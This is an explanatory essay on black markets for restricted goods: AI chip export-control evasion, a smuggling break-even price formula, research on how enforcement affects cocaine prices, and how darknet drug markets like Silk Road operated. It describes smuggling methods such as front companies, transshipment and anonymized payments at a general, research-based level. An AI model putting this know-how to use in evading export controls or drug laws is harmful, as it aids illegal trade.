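# Black markets for restricted technology, from illegal drugs to AI chips and models

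## What makes a market form around a banned product

A black market is trade in goods or services whose sale is illegal for the seller, the buyer or both. Illegal drugs are probably the largest example and certainly the most studied. People also trade illegally in untaxed cigarettes, pirated films and stolen bank details. Since the United States restricted exports of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) in October 2022, a black market has formed for those too. Illegal traders don't publish accounts, so estimates of the size of these markets are unreliable. *In the Shadow*, a review of research on illegal markets by the sociologists Beckert and Wehinger (2011), suggests that worldwide revenue might well exceed a trillion dollars a year, but warns readers to treat every such estimate with great caution.

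Laws make markets illegal in different ways. Heroin itself is illegal. A kidney is legal to have and to donate, but almost every country forbids its sale. A stolen painting is illegal to sell because the seller has no right to it. An advanced AI chip is most like the kidney, because American firms may design, own and use it, and only certain sales break the law. In all these cases, the state refuses to enforce the deal, sets no quality standard for the goods and may prosecute the people involved.

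Many bans produce no significant black market. One forms only if buyers will pay more than the legal price, someone can supply the product, and strangers have some way to trust each other without courts.

### Buyers, supply and trust

A buyer whom the ban shuts out can't get the product at the legal price, meaning the price where its sale is allowed, and will pay more if he wants it badly enough. By contrast, someone who could lawfully buy a television expects a discount on a stolen one. One study that Beckert and Wehinger cite found stolen goods selling at 14 to 38 percent of the regular price. A high black-market price is therefore a sign that buyers have no good lawful alternative. They must also be willing to buy despite any legal risk or scruples.

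Sellers can get a banned product by making it illegally, diverting it from the legal supply, stealing it or copying it. Which of these is practical depends largely on the product. A farmer can grow a banned plant in a remote valley, but nobody can make a leading AI chip in secret, so smugglers have to get chips from the legal supply. Copying differs from the other methods because the original owner still has the product afterwards, and all later copies can be made from a single one.

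A market for a banned product depends on trust, because traders who are cheated cannot sue and anyone they deal with might be working for the police. According to Beckert and Wehinger, traders cope by dealing repeatedly with the same few people, often relatives or members of the same ethnic group, and by relying on reputation or on middlemen whom both sides know. Sometimes a criminal group guarantees a deal and steps in if one side cheats. On one online market for stolen bank data, the administrators gave reliable sellers a "verified" status and took it away from those who sold false records. The threat of violence backs up these arrangements, though traders use violence reluctantly because it attracts attention.

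These substitutes for courts are expensive and hard to scale. Studies of human trafficking, for instance, found that the typical enterprise had three or four people. Standardized products ease part of the problem, because the buyer of a branded cigarette knows roughly what he is getting and the buyer of a chip can test it against its published specification. But a specification doesn't help a buyer judge whether the seller will deliver at all.

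### How lawful goods reach forbidden buyers

A gray market is trade outside the channels that the maker or a government authorized, though the sale may be legal where it takes place. A dealer who buys cameras cheaply in one country and sells them in another without the manufacturer's consent trades in a gray market. The same object can pass through both black and gray markets. For example, an exporter who ships a server on false papers commits a crime, but the shopkeeper who later sells that server in another country may break no law there.

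The false papers matter because of export controls, which require a government license before listed goods, software or technical data go to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Evasion usually begins with a purchase that looks lawful. The next step is diversion, in which someone sends the product on to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it.

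Transshipment means routing goods through a third country, and smugglers use it to hide where goods are going. Most transshipment is legitimate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Best Practices for Industry to Guard Against Unlawful Diversion through Transshipment Trade* (2012) describes it as a routine and growing part of world trade, in which cargo typically waits in a bonded warehouse or free trade zone and leaves again without clearing customs. If the goods do clear customs in the third country and then go abroad again, the bureau calls this re-export. Big ports are useful to smugglers because they handle so much legitimate cargo that inspectors can't open everything without stopping the trade.

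A front company poses as the buyer to hide the real one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), written for firms that sell AI chips, describes several signs that a customer may be a front: it never received such chips before October 2022, it has little or no online presence, its address is a virtual office or a law firm, or the data center meant to house the chips cannot confirm that it has the power or cooling to run them. Many fronts are shell companies, which the Institute for Financial Integrity defines as businesses with a legal structure but no real operations or assets. Shell companies cost little to set up and are not illegal in themselves. A front can also be a real firm with staff and a warehouse, which is harder to spot. American prosecutors have alleged similar schemes in chip smuggling.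 *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorizing chips over mobile networks, describes one in which servers allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore on false end-user paperwork.

A one-sided ban is enforced in the supplying country but not in the buying country. Export controls are often one-sided, whereas most governments forbid heroin whether their country supplies it or buys it. A one-sided ban makes it easier for the final buyer to trust the local dealer, because the buyer can sign a contract, pay through a bank and sue if the goods don't work. The dealer can also advertise. The trade has to be secret only between the authorized seller and the buying country's border, because the police who could most easily find the goods after that have no reason to look for them.

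### The break-even price of a smuggled unit

Smugglers will supply a product only if the price covers their costs, and a short formula gives the lowest price that does. It comes from the economists Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, here with the letters changed. Four quantities go into it, the first three of them in dollars per unit shipped:

- w, the purchase cost;
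- h, the cost of handling, which includes transport, concealment, paperwork and middlemen;
- E, the expected penalty, meaning the chance of punishment times its cost in money;
- s, the chance that the authorities seize the unit.

Suppose a smuggler ships a large number of units. Each one costs w + h + E, whether or not it arrives. Only a fraction 1 − s of them arrive, so at a selling price P the average revenue per unit shipped is P(1 − s). The smuggler breaks even when revenue equals cost, that is, when P(1 − s) = w + h + E. Dividing both sides by 1 − s gives

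P = (w + h + E) / (1 − s)

In an invented example, a server full of AI chips costs $300,000 on the legal market. Smuggling it adds $20,000 for handling and $30,000 in expected penalties, and customs officers seize one server in ten. The smuggler spends $350,000 per server shipped and must recover it from the nine in ten that get through, so the break-even price is $350,000 / 0.9, or about $389,000. That is about 30 percent above the legal price. Of the extra $89,000, handling accounts for $20,000, expected penalties for $30,000 and seizures for about $39,000. Penalties and seizures together make up the risk premium of about $69,000, which is the part of an illegal product's price that compensates sellers for expected seizures and punishment.

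If officers seized one server in five, the break-even price would rise to $437,500. At one in two it would be $700,000, more than double the legal price. If the product instead cost $1,000 to buy and everything else stayed as in the first case, the break-even price would be about $56,700, nearly 57 times the purchase cost, and almost all of it would pay for handling and risk. Illegal drugs resemble this second product because they cost little to produce relative to their street price. The same dollar penalty adds only a modest percentage to the price of an expensive product, and seizures account for more of the markup because each lost item is costly. A smuggler of a cheap product can ship more to replace what is seized. *On Reuter's Contribution to Drug Policy Debate* (Aziani, 2026), a review of the work of the drug-policy economist Peter Reuter, reports that Reuter calls this a "stochastic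 tax", a charge that falls at random on shipments without capping how much arrives.

The formula gives a minimum price, and real prices can be much higher. Becker and colleagues assume that sellers compete, so anyone earning more than break-even soon has rivals. That assumption is doubtful where a trade depends on scarce trusted partners. Aziani recounts that entering the drug business takes contacts, know-how and some means of protection, and that tougher enforcement can raise these requirements most for newcomers. If only five people can obtain servers with plausible paperwork, those five can charge more than $389,000.

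There are also no separate terms for violence or bribes. Becker and colleagues count the cost of doing business without courts as part of what sellers spend on avoiding the law, and an average bribe could be included in h in the same way. But a bribe to a customs officer also lowers s. In their full model, the smuggler chooses how much to spend on evasion to minimize total cost, so a government that raises the chance of seizure can't assume the other terms will stay the same. Violence between traders is harder to include because its level may itself depend on how strictly the police enforce the law. All the terms are also averages, but a person who dreads prison will want more than the average penalty as compensation for taking the job.

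How much a higher price reduces the trade depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. Demand is inelastic when this figure is between 0 and −1, and elastic when it is below −1. Becker and colleagues put it at about −0.5 for illegal drugs, so a 10 percent rise in price cuts consumption by about 5 percent. Elasticity depends largely on whether buyers have substitutes. As the price of smuggled servers rises, a company that can rent computing power abroad or buy a decent local chip will stop buying them sooner than one that can do neither.

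Elasticity also determines whether a price increase raises or lowers total spending. At the 30 percent premium from the server example, buyers with an elasticity of −0.5 would buy roughly 15 percent fewer units but spend about 10 percent more in total, since 1.30 × 0.85 is about 1.1. With an elasticity of −2, they would buy roughly 60 percent fewer units and spend almost half as much. When demand is inelastic, enforcement can therefore reduce consumption and still draw more money into smuggling. The −0.5 figure for drugs also gives some support to the assumption of competition, because a single cartel facing inelastic demand would gain by raising its price further, until demand became elastic.

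### What a ban on AI can withhold

Governments and companies that want to keep advanced AI from certain users can withhold the chips, access to a finished model, or the model itself.

Chips here means the specialized processors that data centers use for AI. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, plus the power and cooling to run them. They are physical goods, and a chip that one customer is using at full capacity can't serve another. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this makes chips much easier to withhold than data or algorithms, which anyone can easily copy once they are published. Few firms can make these chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial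 Superintelligence* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, write that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's designs account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

Ownership of AI chips is much more scattered than production, which leaves a lot of room for diversion. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide to the company that owned them. The rest include chips attributed to China as a whole, chips with smaller known owners, and somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions with no known owner.

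Chips differ in power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chips' specifications, and actual performance can differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A data center drawing 10 megawatts holds roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

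Customers usually access a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. The model stays on its developer's servers, so nothing bulky has to cross a border. The developer, or a cloud company working with it, can refuse a request or close an account at any time, whereas a chipmaker cannot cut off use of an ordinary chip it has already sold. But the developer sees only the account, which may belong to a reseller with a hundred customers of his own.

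California law, according to the National Law Review, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. At first only the developer and perhaps a few partners have the file, so Sastry and colleagues rate the supply of trained models as highly concentrated. They also rate the models as hard to detect, and note that hackers or insiders could steal even weights that a company never released.

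For such a file, w in the break-even formula is close to zero, because another copy costs almost nothing after the first theft. Seizing a copy in transit hardly matters either, because the sender still has the original and can send it again. That leaves handling and the expected penalty, so where nobody punishes the people who pass the file on, the price of a copy can fall to about the cost of downloading it. The buyer would still need chips to run it, though far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

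## Illegal drugs: what enforcement does to price and supply

Cocaine sells for far more than it costs to make. Economists have studied for about forty years how much of that gap comes from law enforcement, so illegal drugs are a good test of whether sellers pass the cost of risk on to buyers.

### The price of cocaine from farm to street

Farmers in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru pick coca leaves by hand and dry them in the sun. Workers in small laboratories mash the leaves with water and sulfuric acid, extract the drug with solvents and refine it into powder. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) gives the price of a kilogram at five points between a Colombian farm and an American street. Sellers dilute the drug along the way, so the last two columns show the price per kilogram of pure cocaine.

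| Stage | Price per kg as sold | Purity | Price per pure kg | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, Colombia | $800 | 100% | $800 | $800 |
| Export, Colombia | $2,200 | 91% | $2,400 | $1,600 |
| Import, Los Angeles (sold by the kilogram) | $14,500 | 76% | $19,000 | $16,600 |
| Mid-level, Los Angeles (sold by the ounce) | $19,500 | 73% | $27,000 | $8,000 |
| Street, United States | $78,000 | 64% | $122,000 | $95,000 |

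The stages of the trade within Colombia account for about 2 percent of the street price. Smuggling the drug into the United States multiplies its price by eight, the largest proportional increase. But in dollars, nearly four-fifths of the street price is added after the ounce dealer sells it.

Ordinary business costs explain little of this. According to Caulkins and Reuter, FedEx would carry a legal kilogram from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, whereas smuggling a kilogram of cocaine adds about $13,500. Street dealers dilute and package the drug by hand because keeping machinery that the police might find is too risky. For 1990, Caulkins and Reuter attribute 33 percent of the cost of supplying cocaine to compensation for the risk of injury or death and 24 percent to compensation for the risk of prison. Street dealers' time accounts for 13 percent, importing for 12 percent (almost all of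 it payment for risk) and seized drugs and assets for roughly 10 percent. The injury and death figure is based on Washington in the late 1980s, when drug violence was near its peak, so it is probably too high for other times and places.

Street dealers add so much to a drug's price because each one sells so little. Caulkins and Reuter illustrate this with invented numbers. A smuggler who moves 500 kilograms a year and wants $5 million for his risks must add $10 to the price of each gram. A street dealer who wants only $50,000 a year but sells 2 grams a day for 250 days, or half a kilogram, must add $100.

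### Enforcement as a tax

Peter Reuter and the policy analyst Mark Kleiman published the standard theory of these markups in 1986, in a paper called *Risks and Prices*. Caulkins and MacCoun (2003), in *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction*, reduce it to one equation:

return on dealing = revenue from sales − cost of the drugs − ordinary business costs − money value of the risks

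Drug dealers' main risks are prison and violence. Dealing takes little skill or capital, so people enter the trade until, after allowing for the risks, it pays no better than their other options. If the police make prison more likely, those options don't change and dealers' ordinary costs are still small, so some dealers quit and the price rises until it compensates the rest for the extra risk. This happens at every level of the trade, and the street price is the sum of the markups.

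Enforcement therefore works almost like a tax that sellers pass on to buyers, though it falls very unevenly on the sellers. In another example from Caulkins and Reuter, dealers face a 50 percent chance of a prison term that each would serve for $500,000, so they all charge enough to earn an extra $250,000. Half of them then go to prison having received only half of what they would have demanded, while the rest earn the same extra money and stay free.

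Seizures raise costs in the same way. If the police seize a third of all drugs every year, the break-even formula implies that traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume. The cost of the lost drugs depends on where the police find them. In the table, a pure kilogram costs $2,400 to replace at the point of export and $19,000 in Los Angeles.

This is why Reuter and Kleiman predicted that seizures near the source would barely affect the street price. If seizures doubled the export price, importers would pay $2,400 more per kilogram. If sellers at each level passed on that amount, the street price would rise by about 2 percent. Reuter and two colleagues projected in 1988 that even doubling the *import* price would raise the street price by only 10 to 20 percent.

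The prediction depends on sellers passing on a fixed number of dollars. Some of their costs, such as the risk that an employee steals the stock, grow with the value of the drug. If all their costs did, doubling the export price would double the street price too. American cocaine prices at different levels of the trade moved roughly in proportion in the 1980s and early 1990s, but they were falling at every level, and a common cause may have pushed them down together. Caulkins and Reuter leave the question open.

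Other evidence favors Reuter and Kleiman. The prices of coca leaf in Peru and opium in Afghanistan have swung widely with little or no visible effect on street prices in Los Angeles or London. In both Europe and the United States, the price of cocaine follows the local price of heroin more closely than it follows the price of cocaine across the Atlantic. This suggests that local conditions matter more than events in the producing countries, which should move cocaine prices in both places together.

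Markups also tend to be steeper where enforcement is tougher. In estimates that Caulkins and Reuter collect, buying ten times as much cocaine lowers the price per gram by about 26 percent in Britain and by 32 to 48 percent in the United States, which punishes dealers more severely.

### More prison, lower prices

Cocaine and heroin prices fell in the United States as enforcement increased, which seems to contradict the theory. The number of people incarcerated for drug offenses rose from 42,000 in 1980 to 470,000 in 2000, according to Caulkins and MacCoun. Caulkins and Reuter judge that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was plausibly more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost a quarter as much. Heroin prices also fell steeply.

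Falling demand is a poor explanation for the drop in prices, because prices fell fastest in the 1980s, when a growing number of heavy users kept consumption up. Market growth may have helped lower prices by reducing dealers' risk per kilogram sold. If the market grows tenfold while police resources grow fivefold, that risk halves. Kleiman called this "enforcement swamping". It could have happened in the early 1980s, although Caulkins and MacCoun doubt it because they rely on estimates that show flat cocaine demand throughout the decade. It can't explain prices after 1988, when the number of chronic cocaine users fell by a third while the prison population kept growing.

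Caulkins and Reuter attribute the fall in cocaine's price mainly to the newness of the market. Cocaine had only just become a mass-market drug in 1980. Importing it took contacts and know-how that people mostly got from existing dealers, so supply may have lagged behind demand, and those already in the business could charge more than they needed to cover their risks. Over the decade, smugglers shifted from Miami to the Mexican border, and full-time street dealers replaced people who had supplied their friends in nightclubs. On this account, the price would have fallen even if the police had changed nothing.

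A fall in violence may partly explain the slower decline after 1990. People over 40 made up 15 percent of those entering treatment for cocaine in 1992 and 47 percent in 2006. Older people are probably less violent, so dealers may have needed less compensation for danger. Caulkins and Reuter concede that there is hardly any data on this.

Dealers may also misjudge their risks. In Washington in the 1980s, a regular street dealer made about $27,000 a year after paying for his drugs, with a 7 percent chance of serious injury and a 1.4 percent chance of being killed. A dealer who charges too little for the risk of prison still takes home cash every night, so he doesn't run out of money as an underpriced shop would, and he can go on undercharging until someone arrests or shoots him. Caulkins and MacCoun argue that even modest errors of this kind could break the link between enforcement and price.

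The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt estimated that cocaine would have become even cheaper without the tougher sentences. That is consistent with the theory that dealers charge for risk, but the record is still strong evidence against expecting more prison time to make an established drug more expensive.

Sudden shocks have sometimes raised prices sharply. In 1989 and 1990, pressure from the American and Colombian governments raised US cocaine prices by 50 to 100 percent at the peak, and the effect lasted about 18 months. Controls on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine raised its price by 59 percent between 1994 and 1995. In Australia, a pure gram of heroin rose from $750 in 2000 to $2,250 in 2001 and still cost $1,500 in 2003. Prices usually return to normal within a year or two, as traffickers find new methods and suppliers.

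Researchers dispute what caused the Australian shortage, but the events before it suggest that breaking up a smuggling organization reduces supply more than seizing its drugs does. Police seized 126 kilograms from one group in Bangkok in January 2000 and about 100 kilograms in Vancouver that September, with no visible effect on the group's markets. Evidence from the second seizure led them to a front company in Fiji, which they dismantled in October, seizing another 357 kilograms. Some accounts say that operation persuaded Asian traffickers to look for easier markets. LSD also became scarce in the United States around 2001, after the authorities imprisoned a few key producers. Cocaine is much harder to disrupt this way because roughly a million Americans sell it at retail each year.

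### How much the ban itself adds

Even if extra enforcement adds little to drug prices, the ban itself may add a lot. Earlier authors often attributed the whole markup between farm and street to prohibition, which implied that it made drugs tens or hundreds of times more expensive. Jeffrey Miron objected in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (2003) that products made from many legal crops have very large markups too. Cocaine sold for 262 times the farm price of its coca leaf and heroin for 844 times that of its opium, but an espresso sold for up to 148 times the farm price of its coffee beans and a beer in a bar for 556 times that of its barley.

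The estimate therefore depends on which legal product a legal drug would resemble. If legal cocaine were marked up like supermarket ground coffee, about threefold, the black-market price would be about 80 times the legal one. If it were marked up like espresso, the black-market price would be twice the legal one, and for heroin about six times. Miron leans toward the espresso comparison because both street drugs and espresso reach the buyer in small, processed portions.

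Miron also compared the street prices of cocaine and heroin with their legal prices. Small amounts of both are sold legally, because American doctors use cocaine as a local anesthetic and laboratories buy both drugs for research. Cocaine cost about the same on the street as it did legally, and heroin cost about three times as much. Very few companies supply the legal drugs, so their prices probably include a monopoly markup. After allowing for that, Miron concluded that prohibition makes cocaine about 4 times as expensive as it would be in an open legal market, and heroin perhaps 19 times as expensive.

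Miron's figures are lower partly because he also counts what illegal sellers save. They pay no sales tax, ignore safety and labor rules and don't advertise, and he estimates that such costs make up about half the price of legal goods. Adjusting for these savings seems sound. The espresso comparison is weaker, because much of the price of an espresso pays for the café and its staff, which cocaine sellers don't need. The other method depends on a guess about the monopoly markup. The true multiple is uncertain, but even Miron's lowest estimate is that prohibition doubles the price of cocaine.

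Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the research on enforcement and prices. They agree that prohibition itself raises prices far above legal levels, but found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises them further, and some weak evidence that it doesn't. The studies are few and flawed, so they don't rule out an effect. Even so, Pollack and Reuter argue that governments shouldn't imprison hundreds of thousands of people on the basis of an unproven effect.

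A simple ban may account for most of the increase in drug prices because it forces sellers to operate inefficiently. They can't advertise, sign enforceable contracts or run a large, permanent shop. Modest policing is enough to impose these handicaps, and doubling the number of officers doesn't double the inefficiency.

Nearly all the research concerns established markets, and new ones may be different. When a drug has few users, buyers and sellers struggle to find each other, and a small police effort creates a large risk for each dealer. In most models of drug epidemics, a market that reaches a tenth or a fifth of its eventual size keeps growing by itself. Caulkins and Reuter therefore expect enforcement to be much better at preventing a mass market than at shrinking one. They admit that there is almost no direct evidence for this, since researchers rarely study markets that never grew.

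### What bans do to consumption

Higher prices reduce drug use more in the long run than in the short run. Caulkins and Reuter cite a study of official records from the Dutch East Indies between 1922 and 1938 that estimated the price elasticity of demand for opium at −0.7 in the short run and close to −1 in the long run. The estimates for Taiwan between 1895 and 1945 were −0.48 and −1.38.

These elasticities allow a rough estimate of how much prohibition reduces use through price alone. With a constant elasticity of −0.5, the figure for illegal drugs used earlier, doubling the price would cut consumption by about 29 percent and quadrupling it would halve consumption. Miron's estimates of the price increase for cocaine span that range. The calculation applies an elasticity to price changes far larger than economists have observed, and it leaves out people who don't buy because the drug is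 illegal or hard to find.

The best-known attempt to measure the whole effect of a ban concerns alcohol. From 1920 to 1933, the United States banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. No one recorded illegal sales, so Miron and the economist Jeffrey Zwiebel inferred consumption from deaths and illnesses linked to drinking and from arrests for drunkenness. In a 1991 paper, they estimated that consumption fell at first to about 30 percent of its level before the ban, then recovered within several years to 60 or 70 percent.

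That partial recovery would make sense if bootleggers needed time to build a supply chain, but the exact percentages are doubtful because Miron and Zwiebel relied on indirect measures. They also found that consumption hardly changed immediately after repeal and took about another decade to return to its old level. So the ban may not have been the only thing holding down drinking by 1933. The Depression had reduced incomes, and habits may have changed.

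A few governments have nearly eliminated a large drug market. Caulkins and Reuter cite China's suppression of opium in the 1950s and say they know of no similar success by a democracy.

### Record seizures and new routes

Cocaine production is at a record high despite decades of enforcement. *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*, part of the *World Drug Report 2026* by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), estimates 2024 production at 4,100 tons (range 3,800 to 4,700), more than four times the 2014 figure. The area under coca almost tripled over the same period, to 385,100 hectares, and farms and laboratories also became more productive. A lack of enforcement is unlikely to explain this growth, because courts around the world convicted about 2.2 million people of drug offenses in 2024, according to UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026*.

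Cocaine seizures also reached a record in 2024, but the latest total comes from the previous year's report, which put 2023 seizures at 2,275 tons and production at 3,708 tons, according to ReliefWeb. The seized weight was 61 percent of production, which overstates the share lost because the production figure is for pure cocaine, while police weigh the drug as they find it. If the seized cocaine were 76 percent pure, like an imported kilogram in Los Angeles, it would contain about 1,700 tons of pure cocaine, a little under half of production.

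The cocaine trade survives losing something like half its output largely because most seizures occur in South America, where cocaine is cheap to replace. At the United Nations' *special event on the presentation of the 2026 World Drug Report* (2026), a UNODC research chief said that the region accounts for nearly two-thirds of seizures. Aziani explains that more seizures may even lead to more production.

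Seizures are a poor measure of enforcement's success because they rise when there is more to seize. UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures* reports a correlation of 0.95 between the amounts of cocaine made and seized from 2005 to 2024. UNODC calculates that the amount left for users after seizures could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024.

When the police make one route dangerous, traffickers find another, a shift researchers call displacement. Over 25 years, four regions were in turn the main supplier of heroin to the United States. Colombia replaced Mexico as the country's main source of marijuana in the late 1970s, after paraquat, a herbicide sprayed on Mexican crops, scared off buyers. When Peru's air force began intercepting planes carrying coca paste to Colombia in the 1990s, Colombian farmers planted more coca.

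The same thing is now happening in Europe, where cocaine seizures rose sevenfold between 2014 and 2023, according to UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026). In 2024, traffickers shifted from the big North Sea ports of Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany to smaller ports in France, Portugal and Spain, where the risk of interception may be lower. Sellers also look for new customers, and Cavalari, Manjarrés and colleagues (2026) see signs of growing markets in Asia and Oceania in *InSight Crime's 2025 Cocaine Seizure Round-Up*.

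Displacement can be slow or incomplete when one country dominates production. Afghanistan long produced most of the world's illegal opium, but its 2023 harvest fell by 95 percent after the government began enforcing a ban in 2022. Other countries have increased production, but not by enough to fill the gap. UNODC expected Afghan stocks to last until the end of 2026, with a major shortage in 2027.

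### The shift to stronger products

A ban gives smugglers a reason to carry the most concentrated product they can get. In 1986, the activist Richard Cowan called this the "iron law of prohibition". A truckload of spirits at 40 percent alcohol holds eight times as much alcohol as a truckload of beer at 5 percent, and during Prohibition American drinkers moved from beer toward spirits. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is roughly 50 times as potent as heroin. If smuggling either drug costs $10,000 per kilogram, it adds $10 to a gram of heroin but only 20 cents to the equivalent dose of fentanyl.

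Researchers have made similar claims about other drugs. Kleiman suggested that tougher marijuana enforcement pushed American smugglers, dealers and users toward cocaine, which is easier to hide. Reuter and Caulkins, in *Purity, price and production*, report a common claim that effective prohibition in Pakistan and Thailand moved those markets from opium to the more compact heroin. They add that bribes strengthen the incentive to ship compact drugs, since a corrupt airport official charges by the kilogram and cannot test what is in it.

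But Reuter and Caulkins also describe evidence that doesn't fit the iron law well. Traffickers could halve the bulk of a shipment by not diluting it, yet many large shipments are impure. The average purity of heroin seized in Turkey between 1999 and 2003 never rose much above 50 percent, even for seizures of more than 10 kilograms. Only 41 percent of German seizures over 100 grams in 2002 were more than 20 percent pure. Heroin typically brings the toughest sentences in the United States, but dealers there dilute it more than cocaine.

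Caulkins and MacCoun also object that if a compact drug is cheaper to supply, profit-seeking dealers should have switched to it before enforcement got tougher. They accept that dealers may stick with a familiar product until the police make it unworkable, but doubt that this explains much overall. Drugs can also get stronger without a ban. Aziani reports that cannabis became substantially more potent in American states that legalized selling it for profit.

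Heroin had been illegal in the United States for about ninety years before fentanyl became widespread there in the 2010s, so prohibition alone can't explain the timing. Cheap synthesis and, later, online ordering made fentanyl practical to supply. Its small bulk was then far more valuable to smugglers than it would have been to a lawful manufacturer. The case that prohibition favors concentrated products is therefore strongest for alcohol, because strong drinks are much less bulky than weak ones and sellers already had both.

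The Afghan opium ban may provide another test. UNODC worries that synthetic opioids will replace the heroin lost to the ban, including nitazenes, some of which are stronger than fentanyl. Seizures of nitazenes have risen in Western and Central Europe, where the drugs have killed hundreds of people. But the deaths began in late 2022, before the 2023 harvest collapsed, so the shortage can't have started the trend.

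## Online drug markets and encrypted phones: trade between strangers

Drug dealers have mostly sold to people they know or who can find them on a street corner. Since 2011, some have also sold by mail to strangers in other countries, through websites called darknet markets. These look like ordinary online shops, but software hides where they are and who uses them. Customers can't dispute a card payment or sue a seller, so the markets' operators had to invent other ways to protect them.

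### A purchase on Silk Road

Silk Road, the first successful darknet market, opened in February 2011. Like eBay, it listed other people's goods, mostly drugs, and took a commission. For *Traveling the Silk Road*, Christin (2012) copied the site's public pages almost daily for six months and described how a purchase worked.

A Silk Road buyer first installed Tor, a free program that relays traffic through a chain of other computers so that neither side can see the other's internet address. Silk Road's web address worked only through Tor, so the police couldn't look up which computer hosted it. But Tor can't protect an operator who reveals his own identity. The FBI arrested Silk Road's founder, Ross Ulbricht, in October 2013 while he was logged in to the site as its administrator.

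The buyer then paid in bitcoin, a digital currency that people can send each other without a bank. Bitcoin accounts don't carry names, but every payment stays on a public record, so an investigator who links one account to a person may be able to trace that person's other payments. Silk Road tried to prevent this by passing payments through a series of single-use accounts.

Silk Road held the buyer's money until the buyer reported that the drugs had arrived. This arrangement, called escrow, stopped sellers from taking the money and sending nothing. However, sellers with more than 35 sales and a month on the site could ask for payment before delivery. In April 2012, the seller of one of the five most popular items cut its price by 20 percent before a site-wide sale and then disappeared, apparently leaving many paid orders unfilled.

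Escrow also left market operators holding large sums of other people's money, which they could steal by closing the site, a theft users call an exit scam. The operator of Sheep Marketplace took $6 million in November 2013, according to *Online Black-Markets*, a study of how these sites work. Evolution's operators left in March 2015 with up to $12 million, according to NDARC's *Drugs & The Internet Issue 5*, an Australian bulletin on online drug sales. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) lists 35 markets, of which 14 closed in suspected thefts by their operators and 7 in police seizures. One technical remedy is to lock each payment until two of the three parties (buyer, seller and market) agree to release it. Evolution advertised this feature, but it didn't work as intended and customers rarely used it.

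The seller then vacuum-sealed the drugs, often just a few grams, and mailed them in a professional-looking envelope with a typed address. Software can't hide this step, because the parcel has to go to a real place and officers can intercept it. Silk Road advised buyers not to use their home address. Sellers could raise their prices to cover the risk of seizure, as the break-even formula implies, and offer loyal customers partial refunds for lost parcels.

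Finally, the buyer released the payment and rated the seller from 1 to 5. Christin found that 97.8 percent of ratings were a 4 or a 5. This figure overstates how reliable sellers were, since people rate generously online (one study of eBay found that over 99 percent of ratings were positive) and some buyers rated the seller before their drugs arrived. But buyers relied on the ratings. When Silk Road stopped showing them for individual items in March 2012, buyers complained so strongly that the operators brought them back within a week.

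A good rating is also worth money to the seller. *Vendor Trust and Drug Pricing on Abacus*, a study of a more recent market, found that sellers with stronger reputations could charge more. A seller who cheats risks that income, which keeps most sellers honest until they plan to leave.

### What happens when police close a market

Many markets made buyers leave a review after every purchase, so researchers can estimate sales by counting reviews and multiplying by the listed prices. Soska and Christin did this for 16 markets between 2013 and 2015. The method seems accurate. One seller's leaked records from a market called Agora showed sales of $3,460 on a day for which the estimate was $3,408.

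In mid-2013, Silk Road had about 1,400 sellers and sales of around $300,000 a day. After the FBI closed it that October, its rival Black Market Reloaded soon picked up much of the lost trade. By late January 2014, total sales across all the markets were far higher than before the closure. The closure didn't stop the trade, though sales might have grown even faster if Silk Road had stayed open.

Sellers could move to another market because they could keep their reputations. Most used PGP, an encryption program that also lets people sign messages with a secret key. A seller who signed with the same key on a new site proved he was the person buyers already trusted. *Online Black-Markets* counts six other markets already open when Silk Road closed, and many of Silk Road's sellers were active on them.

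Theft could hurt sales as much as a police raid. A large theft from Silk Road 2.0, the most prominent successor, caused its sales to fall steeply until April 2014. That November, police from 17 countries closed Silk Road 2.0 and several smaller markets in Operation Onymous. Total sales recovered to more than half their previous level within weeks. Soska and Christin estimate that confidence took two to three months to return after a major closure or theft. In the meantime, cannabis made up as much as half of sales, up from the usual quarter or so, possibly because it carries lighter penalties.

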